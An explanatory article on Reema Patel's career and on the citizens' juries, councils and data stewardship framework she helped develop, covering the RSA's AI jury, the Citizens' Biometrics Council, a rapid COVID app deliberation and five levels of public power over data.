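# Reema Patel on public deliberation and citizens' juries about AI and data

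## Patel's career and the argument that AI needs public legitimacy

Reema Patel is a British researcher who organises public deliberation, in which members of the public meet to learn about a contested subject, question specialists and discuss the issues before reaching considered views. Since 2018, much of this work has been about data and artificial intelligence. Patel argues that AI needs public legitimacy, meaning broad public support for developing and using it. She argues that companies and governments can earn some of that support by giving informed members of the public a say in how AI is built and governed.

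Patel came to AI from local government and economics. *Building a Public Culture of Economics* (Patel, Gibbon and Greenham, 2018) lists earlier posts at Essex County Council, at the New Local Government Network (a think tank) and at Involve, an organisation that promotes public participation in policy. She then moved to the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity, to manage its Citizens' Economic Council. According to a CogX conference biography, *Reema Patel*, she joined the Nuffield Foundation in 2018, in the team that founded the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned with data and AI. There she led research on public attitudes and deliberation while the institute ran the Citizens' Biometrics Council and wrote a framework for participatory data stewardship. After about four years, the polling company Ipsos hired her to head its deliberative work in the UK (Research Live,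 *Ipsos Mori appoints new head of deliberative engagement in the UK*).

Biographies differ on Patel's current job. *Reema Patel*, from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists Patel as "Policy Lead" at the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds British social science. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Reema Patel* lists Patel as policy engagement lead at the Digital Good Network. The network is an ESRC research programme, which probably explains the other title. The safest description is that Patel founded and runs Elgon Social, a research consultancy, and also works with the Digital Good Network.

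### The Citizens' Economic Council

The argument about AI grew out of a project on economic policy, the RSA Citizens Economic Council. The Council ran from 2016 to 2018, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *The RSA Citizens Economic Council*. Its 59 members came from Greater London and Greater Manchester. Each city's group met on four days, and the two then joined for a final summit in Birmingham. The members talked with just over 50 economists, policymakers and campaigners, and wrote a charter of principles for the economy. Separately, the RSA held half-day workshops with 190 people in places such as Port Talbot and Clacton-on-Sea, and with groups such as care workers and disabled people.

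Patel and colleagues expected that participants in this kind of exercise would feel more able to influence the economy, that policy would work better, and that institutions would gain legitimacy, which they defined as the consent of the governed to both the aims and the means of policy. They acknowledged that the Council had no decision to make. They proposed instead that an institution could depart from citizens' recommendations, but would then have to explain why in public and answer for the outcome.

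Patel and colleagues recommended that the Bank of England set up a citizens' panel for each of its 12 regional agents, the staff who gather economic intelligence around the country. On the day their report was launched, Haldane (2018), then the Bank's chief economist, promised in *Climbing the Public Engagement Ladder* to carry out the recommendation "in full" and named Patel among the project's leaders. The plan became two meetings a year between each agent and 24 citizens. This influence is real but modest. The panels give the Bank information about people's lives and a way to explain itself, but the Bank still sets interest rates.

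### How a mini-public works

The Council was a mini-public, a small group that organisers choose to reflect the wider population and bring together to deliberate. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, usually one or two dozen people considering one specific question. A citizens' assembly is larger, often 50 people or more, and usually spends longer on a broader question.

Recruitment ideally starts with sortition, or selection by lottery. Organisers invite people at random and draw a panel from those who accept, adjusting the draw to match the population on traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. They pay members for their time, because otherwise only people who can afford several unpaid days would come. Members receive a question that involves real trade-offs. They hear from witnesses with different views, cross-examine them, and work through the material in small groups, where trained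 facilitators keep confident members from dominating. Organisers ask members to reason on behalf of the community rather than state a personal preference. The group then agrees or votes on recommendations, and whoever has the power to act on them is supposed to reply in public.

In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents recently spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

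Citizens' panels do not measure public opinion. A simple random sample of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.139). If 60 percent of such a panel backed some use of AI, national support could plausibly lie between 46 and 74 percent. For a survey of 2,000 people, the same formula gives a margin of about 2 points. Enlarging the panel would not solve the problem, because after several days of evidence its members know things that the rest of the country does not. Their conclusions may therefore differ from the current views that a survey measures, which include those of people who have never thought about the matter.

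### The RSA's jury on automated decisions

In 2018 the RSA applied the method to AI. Its Forum for Ethical AI convened a citizens' jury on automated decision systems, software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as whom to hire or whom the police should stop. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, paid for it. The only link to Patel that the Forum's publications establish is that the Forum took the Citizens' Economic Council as its model. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is by Balaram, Greenham and Leonard. The second, *Democratising decisions about technology*, credits Brhmie Balaram and Kayshani Gibbon with designing the jury, with help from its lead facilitator, Diane Beddoes.

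Before the jury met, YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults for the RSA. Only 32 percent knew that anyone used AI to help make decisions, and 9 percent knew of its use in criminal justice. About 60 percent opposed automated decision systems in criminal justice, and the same share opposed them in the workplace. The jury was meant to explore the reasons for such views by considering the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?"

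Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales took part in the jury, over four days in May, June and October 2018. A market research company recruited them for a spread of ages, ethnicities and social backgrounds, and for a roughly equal split between people who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. An even split makes for good discussion, but it means the jury's starting opinions were not meant to mirror the public's. The jurors heard 24 expert witnesses and received £355 each for attending every session. The RSA also held two separate workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, reasoning that a roughly representative jury contains too few members of any minority for their experience to influence the discussion much.

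The jurors' views of a system depended heavily on who would run it. They broadly supported AI in the National Health Service, which they trusted and knew was short of money and staff. Their main worry there was that insurers might get patients' data. Police use of facial recognition alarmed them, which the RSA attributed largely to low trust in the police. They were open to employers using software to decide pay rises and promotions, because it might be fairer than a manager, but they also saw that it could be biased. One juror asked whether a mostly white and male company would end up with a system that favoured white men.

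The jurors made recommendations for each stage of a system's development and use. They said designers should train it on unbiased, anonymised data and collect no more than they need. Law and policy should make clear who is responsible for testing and monitoring, and outsiders should audit the system. Once it is in use, people should have a legal right to an explanation and to an appeal, with stronger protection where a wrong decision would do more harm. In every field they discussed, jurors wanted human oversight of significant decisions. Most of these conditions would have been familiar to a data protection lawyer in 2018. The differences in jurors' worries about AI in hospitals, police stations and offices are a more useful finding, and a single survey question about "AI" would have missed them.

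Nobody had promised to act on the jurors' answer. Balaram and colleagues expected companies and public bodies with the relevant authority to respond, and the RSA brought the jurors back in October to discuss these organisations' reactions. The full report came out a year later. This was a weak connection to any decision compared with the Bank of England's response to the Economic Council.

### The case Patel made in February 2019

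Soon afterwards, Patel used the jury as an example in an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute's website, *Public deliberation could help address AI's legitimacy problem in 2019* (Patel, 2019). The article defines public legitimacy as the "broad base of public support" that allows companies, designers and public servants to develop AI that does some good. This is a less demanding idea than the consent of the governed in the economics report. A company could win broad support through clever advertising, and the definition alone does not distinguish that from deserved support. Patel tries to address this problem in some of the article's proposals, notably the demand for governance that is itself trustworthy and open to public influence.

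Patel starts the argument with four events from 2018: the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users; the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, which Uber was testing; a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot; and the mistaken deportation of UK residents. Patel reasons that the events may have harmed the companies' reputations, but that they also harmed everyone trying to use AI and data for social good.

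That is plausible, since most people have no way to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but the article doesn't measure the effect. YouGov's April 2018 survey for the RSA found plenty of opposition while the Facebook scandal was still in the news, but without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can say how much of that opposition the scandals caused. The RSA gives a better documented example in care.data, a scheme to share patients' records. Most experts backed it, but NHS England had to abandon it after an outcry over lack of public awareness and consent. Care.data is good evidence that a lack of legitimacy can end a useful project, but it is weaker evidence for Patel's particular claim, because the scheme failed through its own conduct rather than somebody else's scandal.

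The article then sets out twelve proposals. The one closest to Patel's own practice is to scale up juries and panels, including the RSA's and some that the UK's data regulator was then planning, so that they feed into a national action plan drawn up with government and regulators. This would have given the RSA's jurors a body waiting for their answer, which they lacked. Patel also wants the public involved at every stage of a technology, from the first idea through design, use and governance. A single jury cannot do this, so Patel calls for a lasting infrastructure that gives technologists a reason to respond as public values shift.

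Patel also asks developers to accept compromise and some "slow down", because she believes both industry and society will gain in the long run. In 2019 this was mainly a criticism of technology companies' working culture. The idea has since grown, and in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI laboratories and national governments, to influence how fast the most advanced AI develops.

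Patel pays as much attention to power as to procedure. Patel argues that people cannot discuss data sensibly while they believe that services such as Facebook's and Google's are free, and that organisers should not assume all sections of the public have an equal voice. Patel would rather look for stories that connect different publics than for statements everyone can accept, which are often "lowest common denominators". This preference is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm for juries, which usually produce a list of statements that most participants can accept. But Patel does not rely on juries alone. Patel also recommends going to places where people already discuss these issues, because invited events are expensive, and counts pressure from inside companies as a route to legitimacy, citing the Google employees who pushed the company not to bid for a Pentagon contract.

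### From a few jurors to the wider public

For a jury to build public trust in AI, it has to persuade the millions who were not there. Patel and colleagues had addressed this problem in the economics report, where they wrote that not everybody has to deliberate, but "it must be seen by all to be done". People outside the room must know that the process happened and what came of it, and believe that it was honest and balanced. They may then feel that people like themselves had a hand in the decision, much as they do with a jury in a criminal court.

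The evidence is a poll that Populus ran for the RSA at the start of 2018. In it, 47 percent of respondents said they would trust economic institutions more if ordinary citizens had helped inform those institutions through jury-style events. For regional bodies such as councils, the figure was 52 percent.

Patel and colleagues read this as a sign that knowing about a deliberation improves people's view of decisions. The poll is not enough to show this. Respondents judged an imaginary jury, which cost them nothing and recommended nothing they disliked. People would have to notice a real jury first, and some would then object to its conclusions. Even with an imaginary jury, fewer than half said they would trust national institutions more. The question was also about economics, so extending the result to AI is a guess. Ipsos nevertheless relied on the same two figures some years later in *Citizens'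 juries and assemblies are welcome*, a response to the Labour Party's interest in using such bodies in government.

YouGov's survey for the RSA, which did concern AI, was less encouraging. Balaram and colleagues report that it asked people what would increase their support for automated decision systems and let them choose as many answers as they liked. At most 26 percent chose more public engagement by governments and companies, compared with 36 percent for a right to an explanation and 33 percent for fines or other penalties for organisations that failed to monitor their systems. The engagement option did not mention juries, so the comparison with Populus is loose. Still, the most popular answers look a lot like what the RSA's jurors asked for a few weeks later, which suggests that a jury probably wins wider support mainly when somebody turns its recommendations into rules, and much less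 by having met.

Ipsos suggests testing the recommendations in a larger survey of people who did not take part. This would at least show whether the informed participants' views have diverged from those of the uninformed public.

### Who shapes the verdict

A more basic criticism of citizens' juries is that the organisers write the question, pick the witnesses and usually write the report, so the jury may end up endorsing what the organisers already thought. Some sociologists go further and argue that no witness is neutral, which would mean that better witnesses can change the slant but not remove it.

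The RSA's own account of its jury partly supports this worry. Jurors were anxious throughout about machines taking people's jobs, although the question was about conditions for using automated decisions, and some needed constant reassurance to stay on it. They also tried out a drawing program, the assistant Siri and a chapter of Harry Potter that someone had produced with a predictive keyboard. The results were clumsy enough to calm some people's fears of more general AI. The briefing that defined machine learning also included a disputed forecast, that experts thought AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away. Different demonstrations could easily have made the jury more worried.

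Those who report on a jury also choose which findings to emphasise. On healthcare, the full report mainly stresses the jurors' broad support for AI in the NHS, while the RSA's press release on the same jury highlights their fear that AI would lack the empathy to treat patients as whole people. Jurors may well have felt both, but someone who read only the report would get a different impression of the jury's view from someone who read only the press release.

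Practitioners know about this problem and have ways to address it. The RSA had an advisory group help choose the witnesses, brought in an outside professional facilitator, and trained its own staff to stay neutral. Jurors questioned the witnesses and spent time on their own biases. After each session, the RSA wrote a summary and asked the jurors to approve it. This may be the most valuable protection, because it lets jurors reject views wrongly attributed to them. Ipsos recommends an oversight group for the materials and transparent recruitment by lottery. It also recommends that policymakers risk hearing something uncomfortable, in response to what it calls a legitimate criticism that juries merely entrench the power of officials.

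These measures make crude manipulation hard. They do less to prevent bias from a well-meaning organiser, because the RSA appointed the advisory group, set the question and wrote the final report, using money from an AI company. The RSA states that it designed and ran the project independently, and the jurors' hostility to police facial recognition does not seem like a result the sponsor would have sought. A tougher test would put the same question to two juries with different organisers and witnesses, and compare their answers.

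## The Citizens' Biometrics Council and the pandemic deliberations

In 2020, while Patel led its public engagement, the Ada Lovelace Institute ran two deliberations that asked members of the public when they would accept a new technology. The Citizens' Biometrics Council took 18 months from first planning to final report, while an online debate about contact-tracing apps took ten weeks from idea to findings. Together they offer a rough test of a common objection to Patel's argument, that deliberation is too slow and costly for technology that changes every few months.

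### The survey behind the Council

Biometric technologies identify or classify people from bodily data such as faces, fingerprints or voices. In July 2019 YouGov surveyed 4,109 people aged 16 and over about facial recognition for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019). Ninety percent had heard of it, but only 53 percent said they knew anything about it. Seventy percent would let the police use it in criminal investigations, with appropriate safeguards, and 49 percent would allow it in day-to-day policing. Fifty-five percent wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances, but 65 percent opposed banning it from policing altogether.

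The institute concluded from these answers that the police did not have unconditional support. A later government report, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, cites the 70 percent figure as a sign of high public support but omits the condition about safeguards. The survey cannot show which interpretation is right, because respondents did not say which safeguards they had in mind.

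The survey also reached few of the people with most reason to worry about facial recognition. The technology is typically less accurate for women and people of colour, yet only 236 respondents came from ethnic minorities. Of those 236, 56 percent wanted the public to have a chance to consent or opt out, compared with 46 percent of the whole sample.

### How the Council worked

The institute set up the Council to learn why people held such views and what they would advise once they knew more. In *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, Peppin (2021) credits Patel and Imogen Parker with contributing to the final report. Hopkins Van Mil, a public engagement company, recruited the participants and ran the workshops.

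The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021) explains that a jury might have been too small for such a broad subject and that an assembly might have lost focus. A council was also the most ambitious format the institute could afford.

A market research agency recruited the 50 members in and around Bristol and Manchester, not by lottery but by looking for a mix of ages, ethnicities, social backgrounds and attitudes to data, among other traits. The two groups held about 60 hours of workshops, apparently in total, because the original plan gave each group three weekends of two six-hour days, or 36 hours including breaks. A typical member therefore probably spent about 30 hours in workshops.

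When Britain locked down in March 2020, the Bristol group had met for two weekends and the Manchester group for one. The institute waited, hoping to meet again in person, then completed the work on Zoom in September and October, in sessions of up to two hours. Some members dropped out, and recruiters found a few replacements. Members could no longer sketch ideas together on paper, but some found online sessions easier to fit into their lives, and speakers could join without travelling.

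Like the RSA, the institute held separate workshops for minorities. It set up three Community Voices groups of seven to twelve people, one each for people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people. Each group met for about two hours before the Council began, to suggest topics, and again afterwards to review the Council's findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council. This only partly worked, as LGBTQI+ participants pointed out that the Council had talked much more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. Peppin suggests this may be partly because the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news and partly because some members were uncomfortable with the subject.

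The institute was not neutral, having called in 2019 for a moratorium on facial recognition until proper rules existed. It tried to make up for this by involving people who disagreed with one another. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's head of intelligence and covert policing, sat on the oversight group. The 14 speakers included police officials, biometrics companies and Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. Chiswick also reviewed the final report, as did Ed Bridges, who had won a Court of Appeal case against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition. The RSA had set its jurors' question, but the institute later credited Council members with devising their own: "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?"

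### What the members recommended

The members wrote 30 recommendations in small groups. The whole Council did not have to agree on them, so nobody can say how many of the 50 members supported each one.

The largest set of recommendations concerned law and oversight. Members wanted legislation to limit biometrics, with penalties greater than the profit from breaking the law, and one group wanted prison to be a possible penalty. They also wanted an independent body with the power to license uses, and an ethics committee with representatives from across society. One recommendation was to delay any large-scale introduction of biometrics until the law was in place, which is close to the institute's own moratorium.

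Other recommendations were that a gym or bank should destroy a customer's biometric data when the customer leaves, and that companies should not pass such data to one another. Under the recommendations, people would have to opt in to commercial uses, and would be able to find out in simple language what an organisation holds about them and for how long.

Members disagreed about how accurate the technology must be. One group asked for 99 percent accuracy in policing and at least 95 percent elsewhere, while another demanded 100 percent. Neither specified what the percentage should measure. If a camera scans 10,000 people, including ten wanted by the police, and recognises all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Roughly 91 percent of its alerts will then be wrong, even though it has judged 99 percent of faces correctly. The Ada Lovelace Institute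 cites British police trials with similar results, in which more than 90 percent of matches were wrong. Speakers had discussed false positives with the Council, but the recommendations did not distinguish between these two measures. Specialists would have to do a lot of work to turn "99 percent" into a usable legal standard.

Some speakers asked what would happen if the technology never made a mistake, and so gave the police an even more powerful tool. Most members thought this made little difference, because accurate surveillance also needs safeguards.

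Members also disagreed about policing. One recommendation would allow cameras that scan crowds outside a railway station but not body-worn cameras, on the grounds that body-worn cameras disproportionately affect Black people and other minorities. A young Black member feared that the technology would reinforce the stigma that already led the police to stop people like him for no reason. Another member wondered whether software would be any more biased than officers who already abuse their stop-and-search powers. Some members wanted consent to be central to every use, while others accepted exceptions for health and national security, partly because criminals would opt out.

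Peppin condenses all this into three demands: comprehensive legislation, a single independent overseer and minimum technical standards. The members had asked for an independent body with real power over both public and private uses. Peppin argues that strengthening an existing office, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, would be more practical than creating a new one. That may well be right, but this compromise came from the institute rather than the members. To Peppin's credit, Peppin includes the members' recommendations in full and notes that the analysis is the institute's interpretation.

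### What happened to the recommendations

The institute had told members that it could not promise action because it had no power over policy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, had some power over policy. Its head of technology policy, Ali Shah, had sat on the oversight group and spoken to the Council, which may help explain the ICO's interest.

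In 2022 the ICO worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute to bring the Council back while it was drafting guidance for organisations that use biometric data. Thirty members met ICO staff that November in three online workshops totalling a little over five hours. According to the institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), they felt that the ICO had listened, and they liked its attention to bias, fairness and consent. But 25 of 29 thought binding rules mattered more than guidance. Several doubted that a fine of a few million pounds would trouble a very large company, and some wanted a public register or a licensing scheme so that the regulator could act before harm occurred.

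The ICO put its draft out for consultation in August 2023 and acknowledged that the Council had helped it in "framing what the law expects organisations to do". It has since published guidance on biometric recognition. The Council therefore had a direct link to a regulator, which the RSA's jury never had. However, the ICO can only explain and enforce existing law, and the members mainly wanted new law.

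That was up to the government, which took much longer. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from December 2025 to February 2026. On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies. The Police Reform Bill would set the rules for law enforcement in England and Wales, and businesses would get a separate code, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

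The proposed watchdog resembles the body that the Council asked for, except that members wanted one regime for companies and the police. But the Council at most added evidence of informed public support to a case that lawyers and regulators were already making. In August 2020, before the members had finished, the Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework for police facial recognition. The barrister Matthew Ryder, in an independent legal review commissioned by the institute, also concluded that the law was not fit for purpose.

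### Why the 2025 survey looks so different

The public appears more comfortable with police facial recognition than the Council's recommendations alone might suggest. In February 2025, the research agency Revealing Reality surveyed 3,216 people for the ICO and found that 63 percent were comfortable with it and 18 percent were uncomfortable. The agency's *ICO Biometrics Report* found that 77 percent were comfortable with the police using it on recorded footage to identify suspects after an incident, and 61 percent were comfortable with an officer using a mobile device to identify someone on the spot.

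The survey asked how comfortable people felt, while the Council asked what rules informed people would want. A person can be comfortable with the police using facial recognition and still want a strict law. Over half of survey respondents agreed that police use infringes on privacy and civil liberties, and 56 percent of those who agreed were still comfortable with it. The Council considered banks, shops and gyms as well as the police, and its organisers deliberately included more people from groups at greater risk of harm.

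Some of the survey's results match the Council's views. In the survey, 81 percent wanted police officers to check the software's matches, and accuracy was the most popular priority for regulation. Council members had stressed both. The clearest conflict is over openness, because Council members thought organisations should tell people when they use biometrics, but 61 percent of survey respondents would accept not always knowing about police use if this made the public safer. Perhaps deliberation made members value transparency more, or perhaps the survey posed a trade-off that the Council never faced so directly. Asking Council members the survey's question before and after their workshops would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

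The surveys also don't show much about change over time. In 2019, 67 percent were comfortable with police use of facial recognition on crime-scene footage, but the two surveys described the technology differently. The 2019 survey also used a scale from 1 to 10, which has no midpoint, so everyone who gave a score was counted as either comfortable or uncomfortable. The 2025 survey's seven-point scale allowed a neutral answer, which may account for part of the apparent fall in discomfort from 29 to 18 percent.

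### A deliberation in three weeks

While the Council was on hold, the institute tried a much faster form of deliberation. In *Rapid online deliberation on Covid-19 technologies*, McKeon, Patel and colleagues announced a trial in which a small group would discuss how technology might help Britain out of lockdown. The partners were Traverse, a social research company; Involve, the participation charity where Patel had once worked; and Bang the Table, which makes online consultation software. The organisers paid for the trial themselves, and no public body had commissioned it, so they could be completely open about it, but nobody in government had to reply.

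Over three weeks in May and June 2020, 28 people from Camden and Kent each took part for about ten hours, mostly in seven Zoom sessions. They discussed when technologies such as the government's planned contact-tracing app would be appropriate. The app would warn users who had been near someone with COVID-19, and the government was just starting to test it on the Isle of Wight.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis* (2020) groups the participants' views into four conditions for trust. First, they wanted public evidence that the app worked, because official silence about the Isle of Wight trial had made people suspicious. Second, they wanted independent experts to assess it. Third, they expected clear limits on what data the app would collect, who could see it and for how long, and they proposed deleting the data after a set period, such as 60 days. Fourth, the system had to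 protect vulnerable people, including those without smartphones and those who could not afford to stay at home after an alert. Many thought that using the app should be voluntary, but that people had a strong responsibility to use it. Participants also found that they could not judge the app without knowing whether the country's testing system worked.

That July the institute included lessons from its public engagement in a wider report on pandemic technology. According to Biometric Update's *UK report sees no sure biometric success with COVID*, the institute argued that developers should consult the public at the start and not dismiss difficult concerns as uninformed. The report also drew on the Community Voices groups, so the slow project was producing usable findings months before the Council finished.

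### Is deliberation too slow and too expensive?

Only one of the 29 people who joined the quick version dropped out, and 18 of the 19 who gave feedback found the information clear. The participants' four conditions look much like the Council's main demands, although Council members deliberated for about three times as long. Ten hours may therefore be enough to learn people's general conditions for accepting a technology. However, the same institute analysed both sets of discussions, so some of the resemblance could come from the analysts.

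The losses in detail and in who took part were more serious. Traverse and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2020) acknowledge in *Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* that they could not include anyone who was not already online, a bad gap in a discussion about people without smartphones. They recruited through community groups in places where staff had personal connections. Participants heard from five specialists, including the institute's own director, but from nobody on the team building the app.

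The participants also made no formal recommendations. The organisers thought this would be inappropriate without a policymaker to receive them, and there was too little public evidence for people to weigh the trade-offs properly. The institute itself wrote the ten-point checklist in *Confidence in a crisis*. One of its points, a proposal for an expert group on technology in emergencies, repeats one from an earlier institute report, but a minister reading quickly could easily have mistaken it for the public's conclusion.

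Participants also tended to feel less informed at the end. Of the 24 who answered each survey, the number who felt poorly informed about the app rose from 9 to 13, while the number who felt well informed stayed at 8. The organisers attribute this to people discovering how many of their questions had no answer yet. This seems plausible, since the government had not published the results of its trial. If so, a longer deliberation held at that point would have had the same problem.

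Even ten weeks was too slow for some decisions, including the choice of app design. In June the government abandoned its original app for one based on Apple's and Google's technology, two months before the institute published its findings. The participants' conditions still applied to the new app, because they concerned evidence, oversight and fairness more than software.

The Council's report came out more than five and a half years before the Home Office promised a new law. If the government had wanted the public's advice on facial recognition, it could have run several such councils in that time, one after another, without delaying the legislation.

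Payments to participants were small, at £120 each in the rapid debate, or £3,360 for all 28. Most of the money presumably went on recruitment, facilitation and staff time. Traverse and the institute dropped planned telephone interviews for lack of time and money, and the savings largely affected the people who were hardest to reach. They thought that a little more time and money would have let them include people who were offline, with simple devices and some training.

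The Council's return in 2022 suggests that keeping a trained panel on call is a better way to save time. Within 48 hours of the invitation, 32 of the original members had volunteered, and the ICO got its feedback from three workshops in 17 days. Hopkins Van Mil had set aside time to reacquaint members with the subject but found that they did not need it. A standing panel would also come close to the lasting infrastructure that Patel had called for in 2019. However, the members who come back are probably the keenest, and they become less like the public they were recruited to reflect as they learn more. Replacing some of them each year would help, but the newcomers would need training.

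## The framework for giving people a say over data

The members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council could advise a regulator but not make decisions. In September 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Participatory data stewardship*, a guide to how much power people could have over data, from hearing about a decision to making it. Patel was the lead author, with substantial contributions from Peppin, Parker and three other colleagues. They based the guide on more than 100 case studies.

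### Stewards and beneficiaries

The institute defines data stewardship as handling data responsibly, from collection to use, in a way that involves people and protects their rights. The idea draws heavily on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities look after shared resources such as forests and fisheries. Using data, unlike catching fish, leaves just as much for everyone else. But Patel and the co-authors argue that everybody has a stake in data, and that an organisation holding them should put the interests of the people affected ahead of its own. Participation is part of the definition, so a company that kept its customers' data safe but never asked for their views would not count as a steward.

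Data protection law gives rights to data subjects, the people whom the data describe. The framework also covers anyone else whom a use of data might affect, and calls this wider group beneficiaries. It is wider because data can harm people by leaving them out. For example, medical software trained on scans from mostly white patients may work badly for Black patients elsewhere, who are not data subjects but have good reason to want a say. Under the framework, organisations should therefore ask who has a stake in the outcome, who will feel the effects most directly, and whom the data over-represent or under-represent.

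### Five levels of power

The levels come from Sherry Arnstein, an American health policymaker, whose *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked eight ways of dealing with the public by how much power the public gets. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, try to win people over without giving them any say. Patel and Kayshani Gibbon later used a simpler five-level version in an RSA article about economics. The 2021 framework applies those five levels to data and adds a promise for each, adapted from the International Association for Public Participation.

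| Level | Arnstein's name for it | What the organisation promises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Informing | To tell people how it uses their data | The organisation |
| Consult | Consultation | To listen, and to explain what difference the responses made | The organisation |
| Involve | Placation | To work with people so that its decisions reflect their concerns | The organisation |
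| Collaborate | Partnership | To follow people's advice as far as possible | Both, by negotiation |
| Empower | Delegated power or citizen control | To help people carry out their own decisions | The people affected |

Amsterdam and Helsinki inform residents about the cities' AI systems through public registers. Saidot, a Finnish company, runs the registers, which let readers choose how much detail to see. The hope is that residents will carry out an "armchair audit" of systems that affect them. Patel and the co-authors say they don't know whether people without technical training can do this. They also mention critics who fear that transparency creates an illusion of control, since a resident who spots a problem still needs somebody else to fix it.

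The framework's example of consultation is Manchester's CityVerve project, which began in 2015. Over two years it put networked sensors around the city to collect data on matters such as air quality, transport and health. About 1,000 people attended workshops, and art and performances reached another 11,300. These figures measure attendance, and the case study identifies no decision that residents changed. The report describes this as a common failing of consultation, where the link between what people say and what the organisation does often breaks down.

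The Danish Board of Technology had a much clearer link. From 1986 to 2011 it had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about the implications of new technologies. It ran consensus conferences, in which experts briefed a panel of citizens, who then wrote a report for parliament and the media. Panels on food irradiation and genetic modification recommended that the government should not fund those technologies, and according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, parliament endorsed both recommendations. That is about as much influence as an advisory body can have. The framework lists cost, slowness and the exclusion of people who cannot spare several days as weaknesses at this level. The Board's history also shows that a legal footing may not protect public deliberation from political change. Parliament abolished the Board by law in 2011, and a non-profit foundation took over its work.

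Examples of collaboration were harder to find. In 2021 the authors had not identified any successful pilot that built deliberation into the running of a data-sharing partnership, so their main example was an untested plan. The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, was funding a trial databank on the mental health of people aged 17 to 24 in India, South Africa and the UK. Young people with experience of mental illness would help design it through advisory panels and deliberation.

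The other case of collaboration, UK Biobank, is a doubtful fit. Its 500,000 volunteers have given samples and health data to medical research, and they can withdraw at any time. But collaboration is supposed to mean that people can negotiate over who gets access, and the case study describes no way for the volunteers to do that. Participatory projects ask people for data or labour more often than for help making the rules.

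Salus Coop, a non-profit cooperative, is at the top level. Members of the public founded it in Barcelona in 2017 to share their health data with researchers. Researchers must accept a licence that the cooperative wrote with citizens' help. It requires them to use the data only for health research, work for a public-interest body such as a university, anonymise the data and publish the results free of charge. Members can change or cancel access at any time. Exercising this control takes time, confidence and some knowledge of the rules, so a cooperative tends to attract people who have all three. A cooperative also cannot sell shares to investors and usually depends on grants.

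### One decision at all five levels

In an invented example, a hospital is considering whether to give an AI company 200,000 chest scans, with the patients' names removed, to train software to detect lung cancer. If the hospital only informs patients, it tells them in a public notice which company will get the scans, what for, and how to object. Patients may be able to keep their own scans out of the collection, but they have no influence over the deal.

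If the hospital consults patients, it surveys them before signing anything. Suppose most of them support cancer research but don't want the company to reuse the scans for other products. The hospital considers this, decides and publishes its reasons. To involve people, it could instead convene a citizens' jury of 24, including people from groups that rarely appear in the scans. After several days of questioning the company, radiologists and privacy campaigners, the jurors recommend a three-year licence, a ban on reuse and free use of the finished software for the hospital. The hospital's board has to reply, but it can reject all three recommendations.

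Under collaboration, a panel of patients would join the contract negotiations. The panel might accept some reuse in return for a shorter licence, and the hospital would promise to adopt the agreed terms as far as it could. If the hospital empowered patients, they would hold most of the seats on the committee that controls the scans. Doctors and lawyers would advise them, but the patients could refuse the company access. The company could not use the scans under Salus Coop's licence, which excludes commercial research.

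The Open Data Institute (ODI), which has adopted the five levels in its own work, cites a project that does something like this. In INSIGHT, patients have a say in how medical images are shared and used.

### What it would take for juries to share power

Citizens' juries normally belong at the "involve" level, where the institute lists both the RSA's jury and its own Biometrics Council. The framework's table describes this level in Arnstein's words for placation, in which citizens advise but the powerful keep "the continued right to decide". Arnstein called this "simply a higher level tokenism", a harsh judgement that the friendlier label obscures. By Arnstein's standard, most of the projects Patel worked on up to 2021 were tokenistic.

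That standard is too strict because it counts only formal power. The Danish panels had none, yet they seem to have affected what their government funded. A cooperative with full control over a small dataset that nobody wants may achieve less. But Arnstein is right that advice gives people no protection when the powerful dislike it, and the Danish panels depended on a parliament willing to listen.

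The same method can appear at more than one level. The Ada Lovelace Institute also lists public deliberation under "collaborate", for cases where an organisation builds it into the way it governs data. For the invented hospital's jury to share power, the board would have to promise in advance not to sign a contract without the jury's agreement, or at least to include certain kinds of condition if the jury asked for them. The jury would need to meet before the hospital had chosen a company, and again when the company wanted to use the scans for something new. The framework uses a similar timetable from the charity Involve, which suggests bringing people in to set a project's purpose, then to design its rules, and finally to check whether it has delivered what was promised.

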